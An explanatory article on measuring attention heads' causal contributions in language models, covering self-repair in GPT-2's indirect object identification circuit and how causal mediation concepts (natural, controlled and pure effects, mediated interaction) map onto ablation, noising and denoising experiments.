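# Measuring a neural network component's causal contribution when later components respond to the intervention

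## What it means to remove a part of a language model

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a trained neural network's internal parts produce its output. Much of it relies on a simple experiment in which the researcher disables one part of a language model, runs the model again, and takes the drop in performance as a measure of how much the part mattered. These scores help researchers decide which parts belong to a circuit, the subset of a model's parts that produces some behaviour. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) point out in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that tests of whether a model has unlearned something rely on the same inference.

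The later parts of a language model take the output of earlier parts as input, so removing one part also changes what the later parts compute. Sometimes this change makes up for much of what was lost, which researchers call self-repair, or compensation.

The discrepancy can be large. GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, completes "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to" with "Mary". TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial for a software library used in this kind of research, tests the model on eight prompts of this sort. On average, the model's score for the right name exceeds its score for the wrong one by 3.55. A single attention head, L9H9 (layer 9, head 9, counting from zero), adds 2.99 to that gap. Setting the head's output to zero at the last word should therefore leave a gap of about 0.57, but the measured gap is 2.92.

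L9H9 directly contributes 2.99, but deleting it causes a drop of only 0.63. Two later heads account for most of the difference. L10H7 normally reduces support for the right name, but it did so less after L9H9 was deleted, which offset about 1 of the loss. L10H10 increased its support for the right name by about 0.8. Eight prompts is a small sample, and zero may be an unusual value for the head's output, but *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) reports the same pattern for individual heads in several model families running on ordinary text.

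### A running sum that ends in scores

GPT-2 is a transformer, the architecture behind most large language models. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each one, 768 in GPT-2 small. The list starts as an embedding, which encodes the token and its position. Each layer then adds a number to each entry. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the residual stream and describe it as a channel through which all the layers communicate. Because layers can only add to the stream, a later layer can remove what an earlier one added only by adding its negative.

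Attention heads and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers both add to the residual stream. Attention heads move information between tokens. A head assigns a weight, called its attention, to each token up to the current one, collects information from those tokens in proportion to the weights, and adds the result to the current token's stream. The heads within a layer work in parallel, and their outputs add up. An MLP layer works on one token at a time, using many simple units called neurons. GPT-2 small has twelve layers, each with twelve heads followed by an MLP layer. Rushing and Nanda use "component" for anything that adds its output to the residual stream, whether a single head, a whole attention layer, an MLP layer or one neuron.

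At the last token, the whole computation comes down to this:

r = e + c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ  and  logits = U · Norm(r)

Here e is the embedding, each c is the output of one component, and r is the final residual stream. Norm is the final normalisation, which rescales r to a standard size. The matrix U then turns the result into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A last step converts logits to probabilities. If two tokens' logits differ by 3.5, the token with the higher logit is about 33 times as likely as the other.

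Most of the experiments on this example measure the logit difference, which is the right answer's logit minus the main wrong answer's. This measure has the advantage of staying the same when both names' logits rise equally, so it excludes the effect of a component that only makes names in general more likely to come next.

The figure of 2.99 for L9H9 comes directly from the sum. If we hold Norm's rescaling factor at its value in the run, each component has its own share of the logit difference, and the shares add up to the total. This calculation is called direct logit attribution, and it doesn't involve removing anything. It is exact for one run, but we cannot use it to predict what would happen in a run where c₁ was different, because the later c's depend on the earlier ones in ways the formula does not show. Norm also responds to such a change, because its rescaling factor depends on the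 size of the whole of r. When L9H9 was deleted, r shrank slightly and the normalisation multiplied everything else by about 1.04, an effect of roughly a tenth of a logit here.

### Ablation, activation patching and path patching

To ablate a component, researchers replace its output and run the rest of the model with the replacement. The replacement can be zero, the component's average output over a set of prompts, or its output on an unrelated prompt. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) got noisy results with zeros, so they used averages instead. The noise may have arisen because later components rely on the average output as a constant offset.

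Activation patching uses a clean prompt, on which the model shows the behaviour being studied, and a corrupted prompt, altered so that the model does not. The researcher runs the model on both, stores the activations (the values each component outputs), and then repeats one run with a single component's output copied in from the other. Denoising copies a clean output into the corrupted run to find what restores the right answer, and noising copies a corrupted output into the clean run to find what breaks it. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn that the two directions are not symmetric and can give very different results. According to Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, patching and its derivatives are now the field's standard tools for ranking components.

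Path patching is a narrower intervention that changes only what one chosen receiver, such as a later head or the final residual stream, gets from a component. Wang and colleagues run the model on the clean prompt, but replace one head's output with its output from the corrupted prompt and freeze every other head, forcing it to keep its clean output. They record the receiver's resulting input, then run the model again with only that input changed to match. In this version, MLP layers and normalisation are not frozen, so an MLP layer between the head and the receiver can still respond to the change.

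### Indirect object identification

The prompts about John and Mary belong to a task called indirect object identification (IOI), which Wang and colleagues introduced and which is now the usual test bed for these methods. Their sample sentence begins "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and it should continue with "Mary", the name that appears only once. Wang and colleagues generated such sentences from fifteen templates with random names, places and objects. On 100,000 of these sentences, GPT-2 small had a mean logit difference of 3.56 and gave the right name the higher logit 99.3 per cent of the time.

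One of the two common ways to corrupt an IOI prompt is to swap the names' roles, as in "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". This is still a valid IOI sentence, but the answer is now John, so the logit difference (still counted as Mary minus John) flips from about 3.55 to about −3.55 on the TransformerLens prompts. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, favour replacements of this kind because the model keeps working in its normal way. However, comparing the two prompts can't reveal components that respond only to what the prompts share. Both contain a repeated name, for instance, so the comparison misses a component that detects only that a name is repeated, not which one.

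The other corruption uses three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to". No name repeats and no single answer is right, but the sentence is still grammatical. Wang and colleagues computed their ablation averages from sentences like this, always within the same template, so that an ablated head would lose its information about the names but keep its information about the sentence structure. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest narrow changes for exploring what a component tracks and broad ones for confirming that a circuit is complete.

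Wang and colleagues' circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven groups. The S in "S-inhibition" stands for the subject, here John.

| Group | Heads | Job in the sample sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | L2H2, L4H11 | Copy information about "John" onto the token after its first occurrence |
| Duplicate token heads | L0H1, L0H10, L3H0 | At the second "John", attend to the first one and signal its position |
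| Induction heads | L5H5, L5H8, L5H9, L6H9 | Produce the same signal by a longer route, using the previous token heads' output |
| S-inhibition heads | L7H3, L7H9, L8H6, L8H10 | Carry the signal to the final token and turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | L9H6, L9H9, L10H0 | Attend from the final token to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover heads | L10H7, L11H10 | Attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
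| Backup name mover heads | L9H0, L9H7, L10H1, L10H2, L10H6, L10H10, L11H2, L11H9 | Contribute little in the intact model; mostly raise "Mary" once the name movers are gone |

The name movers are the easiest to verify. On average, they put 0.59 of their attention on the right name, and they copy whatever they attend to. When given a name, each of them places it among its top five outputs more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head.

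The S-inhibition heads affect the output almost entirely through other heads. They carry information about where the repeated name first appeared and which name it is. Wang and colleagues patched in versions of these heads' outputs with one or both signals altered and found that position mattered more. The logit difference was close to 2.31 times the position signal plus 0.99 times the name signal, where a signal counts as 1 when correct and −1 when inverted (a scrambled name signal counts as 0). Inverting both signals changed the logit difference from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model favored John about as strongly as it had favored Mary. A method that measures only what each head adds directly to the logits would largely miss this group.

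Wang and colleagues speculated that the negative name movers, which work against the right answer, hedge against confident mistakes. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) later described how one of these heads, L10H7, behaves on text in general. When earlier layers already predict a token that has appeared before in the text, the head attends to the earlier occurrence and lowers the token's score. This explains its part in the opening example fairly well. Deleting L9H9 weakens the prediction of "Mary" that reaches L10H7, so L10H7 lowers the score of "Mary" by less.

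Backup heads respond by a different mechanism. McDougall and colleagues found that the name movers' output reduces the backup heads' attention to names and increases the negative heads' attention to them. Without the name movers, the backup heads attend to names more and copy them more, while the negative heads attend to names less and suppress them less. Both changes push the logit difference back up.

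Wang and colleagues found the backup heads while checking whether they had overlooked any name movers. They removed all three known name movers at once and were surprised that the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a loss of 0.28 out of 2.57 in a more recent run. Wang and colleagues defined the backup heads as the eight heads, outside the other groups, whose influence on the logits exceeded 2 per cent after the removal, a cut-off they call arbitrary. Only four of the eight behave much like name movers in the intact model. Two others copy both names about equally, L11H2 favours the wrong name, and L9H7 attends to the second "John" and writes against it.

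Why a model would have such heads is unclear. Wang and colleagues guessed that the cause was dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network and so rewards redundancy. Dropout cannot be the full explanation, because McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, observed compensation between attention layers in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without it. The usual description, in which a dormant head becomes active and takes over, is also in some doubt. Ahmad and colleagues argue that the components that seem to compensate were already opposing the removed signal in the intact model, at a fixed strength, and that the removal merely ends that opposition. This description clearly fits L10H7 better. It is harder to say whether it also fits a head like L10H10, so "respond" is a safer term than "take over" until there is evidence on this.

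A removed name mover gets a low score, and Gong and colleagues observe that ordinary scores can underestimate the backup heads as well, because those heads have little to do in the intact model. L10H10, for example, looks like a minor head until L9H9 is removed. Both heads' scores depend on what the rest of the model was doing and on whether the experimenter let later components change or held them fixed. The scores for L9H9 so far are 2.99 and 0.63, and neither is a measurement error. The remaining questions are which number should count as the head's contribution and which other components were free to respond when the experimenter measured it.

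## Total, controlled and natural effects

Epidemiologists faced the same ambiguity long before anyone studied the components of language models. Suppose a programme helps people stop smoking, and they then have fewer heart attacks. Some of the benefit may come through blood pressure, because quitting also makes hypertension less likely. Robins, Richardson and Shpitser (2021), in *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis*, use this case to ask what fraction of the benefit does not come through hypertension. Hypertension is a mediator, meaning that the treatment changes it and it changes the outcome. To isolate that fraction, we have to imagine people who quit while their blood pressure stayed unchanged, and "unchanged" can reasonably mean several things.

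Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, showed that comparing quitters with smokers who have the same blood pressure can give a biased estimate of the direct effect, although this was then the most common way to estimate one. Someone who develops hypertension despite quitting may be less healthy in other ways than someone who develops it while still smoking. Robins and Greenland defined the effects by what would have happened to the same person under different combinations of treatment and mediator. Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, adopted their "pure" direct effect and, according to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015), renamed it "natural". In 2013 the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele gave the interaction between treatment and mediator its own term.

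### Two prompts, four runs

A language model fits the same scheme if the prompt is the treatment, with a as the clean prompt and a′ as the corrupted one. The mediator M is here the activation of one attention head, and Y is the output, for instance the logit difference. M(a) and Y(a) are the head's activation and the model's output on the clean prompt. Y(a, m) is the output on the clean prompt when the researcher sets the head's activation to m. Setting the head to the value it would have had anyway changes nothing, so Y(a, M(a)) = Y(a).

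Two prompts and two sources for the head's activation make four possible runs:

| | Head's activation from the clean prompt | Head's activation from the corrupted prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Model runs on the clean prompt | Y(a), the ordinary clean run | Y(a, M(a′)), noising |
| Model runs on the corrupted prompt | Y(a′, M(a)), denoising | Y(a′), the ordinary corrupted run |

The total effect of the prompt is the difference between the two ordinary runs:

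TE = Y(a) − Y(a′)

For the IOI prompts with swapped names, this is 3.55 − (−3.55), or 7.1.

The mixed runs let us divide the total up. The pure direct effect starts from the corrupted run and switches the prompt to the clean one, while the head keeps its corrupted value:

PDE = Y(a, M(a′)) − Y(a′)

In the smoking example, this corresponds to giving each quitter the blood pressure that he or she would have had as a smoker. The pure indirect effect also starts from the corrupted run, but changes only the head:

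PIE = Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′)

These two do not generally add up to the total effect. To see why, we can go from the corrupted run to the clean run in two steps. If the prompt switches before the head does, that step is the PDE. The head then switches while the rest of the model is already working on the clean prompt, and this step is the total indirect effect:

TIE = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′))

If the head switches before the prompt does, its step is the PIE, and the rest of the distance is the total direct effect:

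TDE = Y(a) − Y(a′, M(a))

Either way we end up at the clean run, so TE = PDE + TIE = PIE + TDE. Robins and Greenland gave both of these decompositions. The head's step has a different size in each whenever its influence depends on what the rest of the model is carrying. That difference is the mediated interaction:

INT = TIE − PIE = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′)) − Y(a′, M(a)) + Y(a′)

Putting PIE + INT in place of TIE gives VanderWeele's three-way decomposition:

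TE = PDE + PIE + INT

The interaction also equals TDE − PDE, as the four terms show, so the arithmetic gives no reason to credit it to the head rather than to everything that bypasses the head. A positive interaction means that the head contributes more to the output when the rest of the model is running on the clean prompt, and a negative one means that it contributes less.

A treatment's entire effect can come from its interaction with the mediator. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* retells an example from Judea Pearl and Dana Mackenzie, in which a drug activates a protein and then attacks a disease together with it. The direct effect is zero because the drug does nothing without the activated protein, and the pure indirect effect is zero because the protein does nothing without the drug. The treatment still works because the two act together. Statisticians often regard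 mediated interaction as a nuisance, but Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, argue that it can carry important clinical and biological information. The drug example supports their argument, since an analyst who dropped the interaction would conclude that the drug does nothing.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues applied the decomposition to activation patching. Noising a head measures its total indirect effect, and denoising measures its pure indirect effect, so the difference between the two scores is the mediated interaction. They found that some heads in real transformers have large interactions.

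### An example with numbers

Let A be 1 for the clean prompt and 0 for the corrupted one, and let the mediator simply copy it, so that M = A. The output is

Y = A + 2M + 3AM

The clean run gives 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 and the corrupted run gives 0. The output is 1 when A is 1 and M is held at 0, and 2 when A is 0 and M is set to 1. These four outputs determine every effect defined so far.

| Effect | Definition | Value |
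|---|---|---|
| Total | Y(a) − Y(a′) | 6 |
| Pure direct | Y(a, M(a′)) − Y(a′) | 1 |
| Pure indirect | Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′) | 2 |
| Mediated interaction | TIE − PIE | 3 |
| Total direct | Y(a) − Y(a′, M(a)) | 4 |
| Total indirect | Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′)) | 5 |

The pure direct effect, the pure indirect effect and the interaction add up to the total effect, 1 + 2 + 3 = 6. In this example, they also match the three terms of the formula, because A and M are both 0 in the corrupted run.

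Noising gives M a score of 5, or 83 per cent of the total effect, and denoising gives it a score of 2, or 33 per cent. Both measurements are correct. They differ because the term 3AM is nonzero only when both A and M are present, so taking M out of the clean run removes the term, while adding M to the corrupted run doesn't restore it.

### Fixing the mediator at a chosen value

The controlled direct effect has the simplest reading of "unchanged". The experimenter picks a value m, forces the mediator to take it in both runs, and sees what the prompt does to the output:

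CDE(m) = Y(a, m) − Y(a′, m)

In the example, the controlled direct effect with M fixed at m is 1 + 3m. It is 1 at m = 0 and 4 at m = 1. These equal the pure and total direct effects, respectively, because M takes the values 0 and 1 on the two prompts. Fixing M at its average over the two prompts, 0.5, gives 2.5, which does not equal any natural effect.

Pearl illustrates the difference between controlled and natural effects with a drug that causes headaches, which patients treat with aspirin. One patient takes aspirin only if given the drug, and the drug works for this patient only in combination with aspirin. The drug's natural direct effect is zero, because it is defined with aspirin held at the level the patient would take without the drug, which is none. The controlled direct effect is also zero if we withhold aspirin from everyone, but not if we give it to everyone.

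Which effect to measure depends on the decision. A doctor deciding whether to recommend aspirin during treatment needs the drug's controlled effects with and without aspirin. A manufacturer hoping to eliminate the headaches the drug causes needs its natural effect, because patients would still take aspirin for headaches with other causes, each in their own amount. Pearl calls the controlled effect prescriptive and the natural effect descriptive.

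In a linear model the choice makes no difference. Without the term 3AM, the controlled direct effect at every m and the pure and total direct effects would all be 1, and the interaction would be 0. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* gives this as the reason the distinction was never needed in the older literature on direct effects, which used linear equations.

There is no controlled indirect effect. Holding a variable constant blocks every route through it, but isolating the route through M would require blocking the direct route from A to Y, which contains no variable to hold. Holding A constant would block that route, but it would also keep M from changing. Pearl's solution is to hold A at its corrupted value and set M to M(a), the value it would have had on the clean prompt. The resulting change in Y is the pure indirect effect, and measuring it requires knowing M(a),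 which is not needed for the controlled direct effect.

Subtracting the controlled direct effect from the total effect doesn't reliably give an indirect effect. In the example, the difference is 5, 3.5 or 2, depending on the choice of m. It can even be positive when nothing passes through the mediator. Suppose M is 1 on both prompts. The output is then 6 on the clean prompt and 2 on the corrupted one, so the total effect is 4. The controlled direct effect at m = 0 is still 1, which leaves a difference of 3 even though switching prompts doesn't change M.

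Both natural indirect effects are 0 in this case because M(a) and M(a′) are the same. In *On relation between separable indirect effect, natural indirect effect, and interventional indirect effect*, Chen and Lin (2025) apply a formal version of this test, which requires a measure of indirect effect to be zero if, for every individual, either the treatment doesn't change the mediator or the mediator doesn't change the outcome. The natural indirect effect always passes, and they regard it as the most fundamental of the measures they compare.

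The leftover 3 is called the reference interaction in a later four-way decomposition by VanderWeele, which *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* describes. The reference interaction is the pure direct effect minus the controlled direct effect. It arises because the prompt's direct effect depends on the mediator's value, even if the prompt doesn't change that value. In the original example, with M = A and the mediator fixed at 0.5, the reference interaction is 1 − 2.5 = −1.5, and the total effect of 6 splits into 2.5 − 1.5 + 3 + 2. Changing the mediator's fixed value, m, changes how the pure direct effect is divided between the controlled direct effect and the reference interaction, but leaves the mediated interaction and the pure indirect effect unchanged.

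### Two meanings of "natural indirect effect"

Pearl defined the natural indirect effect with the treatment held at its reference value. With the corrupted prompt as the reference, this is Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′), also called the pure indirect effect, which equals 2 in the example. VanderWeele uses the same name for the effect with the treatment switched on, Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′)), also called the total indirect effect, which equals 5. Vaidyanathan and colleagues follow VanderWeele's definition and mention the discrepancy in a footnote. Chen and Lin also use it, as do Andrews and Didelez (2020) in *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis*.

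VanderWeele's usage has the advantage that the natural direct and natural indirect effects add up to the total, here 1 + 5 = 6. Under Pearl's, they add up to only 3, because the sum leaves out the interaction. Pearl instead proves that the total effect of going from a′ to a equals the indirect effect of that change minus the natural direct effect of the reverse change, from a back to a′. In the example, the reverse change starts from the clean run, keeps M at 1 and switches A to 0, so the output falls from 6 to 2. The direct effect of the reverse change is therefore −4, and the total effect is 2 − (−4) = 6.

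The theorem explains much of the confusion about the names of these effects. Reversing the direction of the change turns a pure effect into a total one and flips its sign. If we regard noising as a change from the clean prompt to the corrupted one, the clean prompt is the reference and noising yields a pure indirect effect of −5. If we take the corrupted prompt as the reference instead, the same experiment yields a total indirect effect of 5. A paper that says only that patching measures "the natural indirect effect" could therefore mean either number. Readers can tell which from the formula or from the run that the experimenter started from. Below, whenever the prompt is the treatment, the corrupted prompt is the reference.

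### The prompt or the head as the treatment

Researchers who describe direct and indirect effects in a language model don't always mean effects of the same treatment, which is a larger source of confusion.

So far the treatment has been the prompt, which makes the head a mediator. Noising the head measures how much of the prompt's effect on the output depends on it. For the swapped IOI prompts, the score is a part of the 7.1-logit difference between the two runs, though it may be negative for some heads. The "direct" effect is whatever reaches the output without this head, and it may involve most of the model.

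But we can also take the head's activation as the treatment. The prompt then stays clean throughout, and the researcher changes the activation from M(a) to M(a′). Everything after the head may respond to this. The output changes by

Y(a, M(a′)) − Y(a)

which is the noising score with its sign reversed. Because the head is now the variable that the experimenter changes, and nothing downstream is held fixed, this is the head's total effect. The later heads and MLP layers are its mediators. Its direct effect is what the head itself adds to the logits, and its indirect effect is what the later components do in response.

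So the same measurement is an indirect effect if the prompt is the treatment and a total effect if the head is. The claim that "the indirect effect of L9H9 is small" can therefore mean two different things. If the prompt is the treatment, it means that little of the prompt's influence depends on the head. If the head is the treatment, it means that later components hardly react to the head, which is false for L9H9.

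The figures of 2.99 and 0.63 belong to the second reading, because both describe deleting L9H9 while the prompt stays the same. The total effect of the deletion is a loss of 0.63. Its natural direct effect is a loss of 2.99, since direct logit attribution in effect keeps the later components and the normalisation at their values from before the deletion. The indirect effect is the difference, a gain of 2.36, which is the self-repair. When a later component's response has the same sign as the head's own contribution, the indirect effect adds to the loss instead, as it normally does for the S-inhibition heads.

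Deletion also has no counterpart when the prompt is the treatment, at least without further assumptions. The decomposition requires M(a′), the value the head takes on an actual corrupted prompt. Vaidyanathan and colleagues note that no input produces an activation averaged over many prompts, so the average defines neither a pure indirect effect nor an interaction. Zero doesn't define them either, unless a corrupted prompt happens to bring the head to zero.

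When the head is the treatment and the normalisation's rescaling factor is held constant, all contributions to the logits add, so there is no interaction between the head and its mediators. The head's pure and total indirect effects are therefore equal. Its direct effect on the logits is also the same whether we freeze the later components at their clean values, at their averages or at zero, but only if we freeze all of them. If some MLP layers remain free to respond, their outputs may well depend on the values at which we froze the rest.

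### Backup and erasure in two small networks

A head's direct effect can differ from its total effect, as in 2.99 against 0.63, and its noising score can differ from its denoising score. Two networks small enough to work out by hand show that these gaps don't both reflect the same compensation. The networks are illustrations rather than models of real heads.

In each of them a signal S is 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. A head copies it, so M = S. One later component also adds to the output. In the backup network, this component supplies 0.7 if the signal is present and the head is silent:

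Y = M + B, with B = 0.7·S·(1 − M)

In the erasure network, the later component always removes 70 per cent of what the head wrote:

Y = M + E, with E = −0.7·M

Ablating the head sets M to 0, which is also its value on the corrupted prompt, so ablation and noising are the same experiment here.

| | Backup | Erasure |
|---|---|---|
| Output on the clean prompt | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Clean prompt, M ablated | 0.7 | 0 |
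| Clean prompt, M ablated, later component frozen at its clean value | 0 | −0.7 |
| Output on the corrupted prompt | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupted prompt, M set to its clean value | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| **Loss from ablating or noising M** | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| **Direct effect of M** | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| **Gain from denoising M** | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| **Mediated interaction** | −0.7 | 0 |

In both networks, ablating the head lowers the output by 0.3, although the head contributes 1.0 directly. A researcher who measured only these two quantities would find 0.7 of self-repair in each network and could not tell them apart. After the ablation, B rises from 0 to 0.7 in the backup network, while E goes from −0.7 to 0 in the erasure network because there is nothing left to erase.

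Denoising does separate the two networks. Putting the clean activation into the corrupted run gives the full 1.0 in the backup network, because B depends on the signal, which is absent from that run. It gives only 0.3 in the erasure network, because the eraser responds to the head in the same way on either prompt. The interaction is −0.7 for backup and 0 for erasure. It shows whether the later component's response to the head also depends on something else that differs between the prompts.

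The meaning of "direct effect" also depends on the treatment. When the head is the treatment, the direct effect is 1.0 in both networks. When the prompt is the treatment, the direct effect is the output after noising the head minus the output of the corrupted run, which is 0.7 for backup and 0 for erasure. In the backup network, B produces all of that 0.7, so it counts as a mediator when the head is the treatment but supplies the whole direct effect when the prompt is.

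A negative interaction is not a reliable test for backup, though, because an eraser can also produce one. If the eraser worked only when the signal is present, with E = −0.7·S·M, ablation would still lower the output by 0.3 and the direct effect would still be 1.0. Denoising would now give 1.0, since nothing erases the head's output on the corrupted prompt. These scores, including the interaction of −0.7, are the same as in the backup network. To distinguish the two networks, we would have to look at the later component itself, which on the clean prompt contributes nothing in the backup network and −0.7 in this one.

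The gap between noising and denoising can also appear without any self-repair. Suppose the later component adds 0.7·(1 − S)·M, so it amplifies the head only when the signal is absent. On the clean prompt it adds nothing, with or without the head, so the head's direct and total effects are both 1.0. Denoising gives 1.7, so the interaction is again −0.7, even though no component compensated for the head's removal.

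### Cross-world quantities

Epidemiologists have long been wary of natural effects because they depend on quantities that nobody can observe. One such quantity is Y(a, M(a′)), the outcome for a person who receives the treatment but whose mediator has the value it would have had without the treatment. We can observe M(a′) for that person only by withholding the treatment, and then we can't observe their outcome under treatment. Robins and colleagues call such a quantity cross-world because it assigns two different values to the same treatment.

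Randomisation doesn't solve this. From it we can learn the average outcome of treated people whose mediator we set to m, and how often the mediator takes each value among untreated people, but not how the two are related within a person. Imagine two towns where nobody recovers untreated and half the people would have the mediator without treatment. In the first town, treated people recover exactly when their mediator has the value it would have had without treatment. In the second, they recover exactly when it doesn't. Whichever value we set the mediator to, half of treated people recover in both towns. But the natural direct effect is 1 in the first town, where everyone would recover if treatment left the mediator unchanged, and 0 in the second.

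No trial could distinguish the towns. In both, half of the treated people recover if the experimenters give everyone the mediator, and half recover if they give it to no one. If the experimenters leave the mediator alone, we assume each treated person has a 50% chance of having it, so half recover in this case too. Andrews and Didelez give a formula for the range of natural direct effects compatible with such data, and for these towns that range is 0 to 1.

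To get a single number, epidemiologists usually assume cross-world independence:

Y(a, m) is independent of M(a′), for every m

This assumption means that knowing what a person's mediator would be without treatment would not help us predict their outcome under treatment with the mediator set to m. We can then calculate the average of Y(a, M(a′)) from ordinary data by taking the average outcome under treatment at each value of the mediator and weighting it by how often that value occurs without treatment. For the towns, this gives a natural direct effect of 0.5, which is wrong for both.

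Andrews and Didelez describe a more realistic violation than the contrived example of the towns. Knee replacement may improve older people's quality of life partly by letting them walk faster. Suppose that a gene damages the natural knee joint and also makes scarring after an operation more likely. Carriers walk slowly without surgery. The artificial joint removes that handicap, but the scars lower their quality of life. People who would walk slowly without surgery therefore tend to have a worse quality of life after it, which the assumption rules out. The usual checks for confounding would not reveal the problem, because the gene affects walking speed only in people without surgery and scarring only in people with it.

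According to Andrews and Didelez, checking the assumption would take a crossover trial without carryover, in which each person goes through one condition, returns completely to their starting state, and then goes through the other. This is rarely possible. Robins and Greenland showed that even a crossover trial isn't enough if the experimenters can randomise only the exposure, because they must also be able to set the mediator. Statisticians have proposed substitutes for the natural effects to avoid cross-world quantities, but Chen and Lin conclude that these substitutes meet their criterion for an indirect effect only under assumptions that make them equal to the natural indirect effect.

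A researcher can run an ideal crossover trial on a neural network, because the weights don't change between runs and nothing carries over from one prompt to the next unless the researcher puts it there. Noising the head produces Y(a, M(a′)) itself, so the researcher doesn't need to assume cross-world independence. It gives the effect for each pair of prompts, whereas a medical study would give an average over people. In the first town, for example, the researcher would find that every case recovers.

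Isolating one route remains difficult when an earlier component (a "recanting witness") feeds both that route and another one around it. Isolating it requires intervening on single connections rather than on whole components.

The result also depends on the choice of corrupted prompt. For a head that detects only that some name is repeated, M(a) and M(a′) are almost equal on the swapped IOI prompts, so its pure and total indirect effects are close to zero regardless of how the head affects the output.

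## Experiments that swap one component's activation between two prompts

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) brought mediation analysis to language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, a study of gender bias. They gave GPT-2 prompts such as "The nurse said that" and divided the probability of "he" as the next word by the probability of "she". For this prompt, the probabilities were 3.1 and 22.4 per cent, a ratio of about 0.14. For "The man said that", the ratio was about 13.1. They defined the total effect of changing "nurse" to "man" as the proportional increase in the ratio, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 93.

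To find a neuron's indirect effect, they ran the model on the "nurse" sentence with the neuron set to its value from the "man" sentence. To find the direct effect, they ran it on the "man" sentence with the neuron kept at its "nurse" value. If "man" is a and "nurse" is a′, the first run is Y(a′, M(a)), so they measured the pure indirect effect, expressed as a proportional change. In later terminology, they were denoising, although neither sentence is a damaged version of the other.

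To test attention heads, they used longer sentences, such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", which the model could continue with "was caring" or "was screaming". They changed "she" to "he" and copied a head's attention weights, rather than its output, from one prompt to the other. Only a few heads had much effect. In GPT-2 small, changing ten well-chosen heads had as much effect as changing all 144, and the first six their search picked were all in layers 4 and 5.

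They also found that the direct and indirect effects of the top heads added up to roughly the total effect, which surprised them in such a nonlinear model. An appendix to their paper proves that the sum is exact if, for every sentence,

Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′)) = Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′)

In other words, the total indirect effect has to equal the pure indirect effect, so that the mediated interaction is zero. To check this, they plotted the two effects against each other for every head and sentence. The best-fitting line had a slope of 1.04, an intercept of 0 and an R² of 0.78. The two effects were therefore nearly equal on average, but the line left about a fifth of the variation unexplained, so some heads could still have had interactions on some sentences.

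According to Vaidyanathan and colleagues, later researchers rarely questioned the assumption. Those researchers also used one name, "activation patching", for both directions of the experiment. Zhang and Nanda define it as denoising and leave the other direction to future work. *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026), on vision-language models, also uses the term for denoising, while *HydraHead* (2026) uses it for noising. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, offers both, with noising as the default. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* that most methods that search for circuits automatically rely on noising. The term "activation patching" alone therefore doesn't show whether a score is a pure or a total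 indirect effect.

### Why noising includes the interaction

Vaidyanathan and colleagues' proof relies on the residual stream being a sum. When a head adds its output to the stream, the stream already contains everything that earlier layers wrote, and the other heads in the same layer add their outputs at the same point. They call all of this the bypass, because it reaches the later layers without going through the head. Let h be the head's output on the clean prompt and r the bypass, with h′ and r′ for the corrupted prompt. The later layers receive only the sum of the two, so we can write the final output as a function Ψ of that sum. The four runs are then:

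| Run | Output |
|---|---|
| Clean | Ψ(r + h) |
| Noising | Ψ(r + h′) |
| Denoising | Ψ(r′ + h) |
| Corrupted | Ψ(r′ + h′) |

The two scores are

noising score = Ψ(r + h) − Ψ(r + h′)

denoising score = Ψ(r′ + h) − Ψ(r′ + h′)

The noising score and the pure indirect effect both measure the effect of changing the head's activation from h′ to h. The bypass carries the clean prompt for the noising score and the corrupted prompt for the pure indirect effect. The noising score therefore exactly equals the pure indirect effect plus the mediated interaction. This holds for every pair of prompts, whatever the later layers do. It requires only that the head cannot affect its own bypass, which is always true because the earlier layers have already finished and heads within a layer do not read one another's output.

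In an IOI prompt, the bypass carries the names and signals about which name is repeated. After noising, later heads can use this information to make up for the missing output, as in the small backup network. After denoising, the bypass carries information about a different sentence, so this compensation lowers only the noising score.

### Curvature and the distance between the prompts

The same notation gives the size of the interaction. Let δ_M = h − h′ be the change in the head's output between the prompts and δ_B = r − r′ the change in the bypass. Starting from the corrupted stream, adding δ_M gives the denoised stream, adding δ_B gives the noised one, and adding both gives the clean one. The four streams are the corners of a parallelogram. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that

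INT = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

where H̄ is the average, over the parallelogram, of the Hessian of Ψ, the table of its second derivatives.

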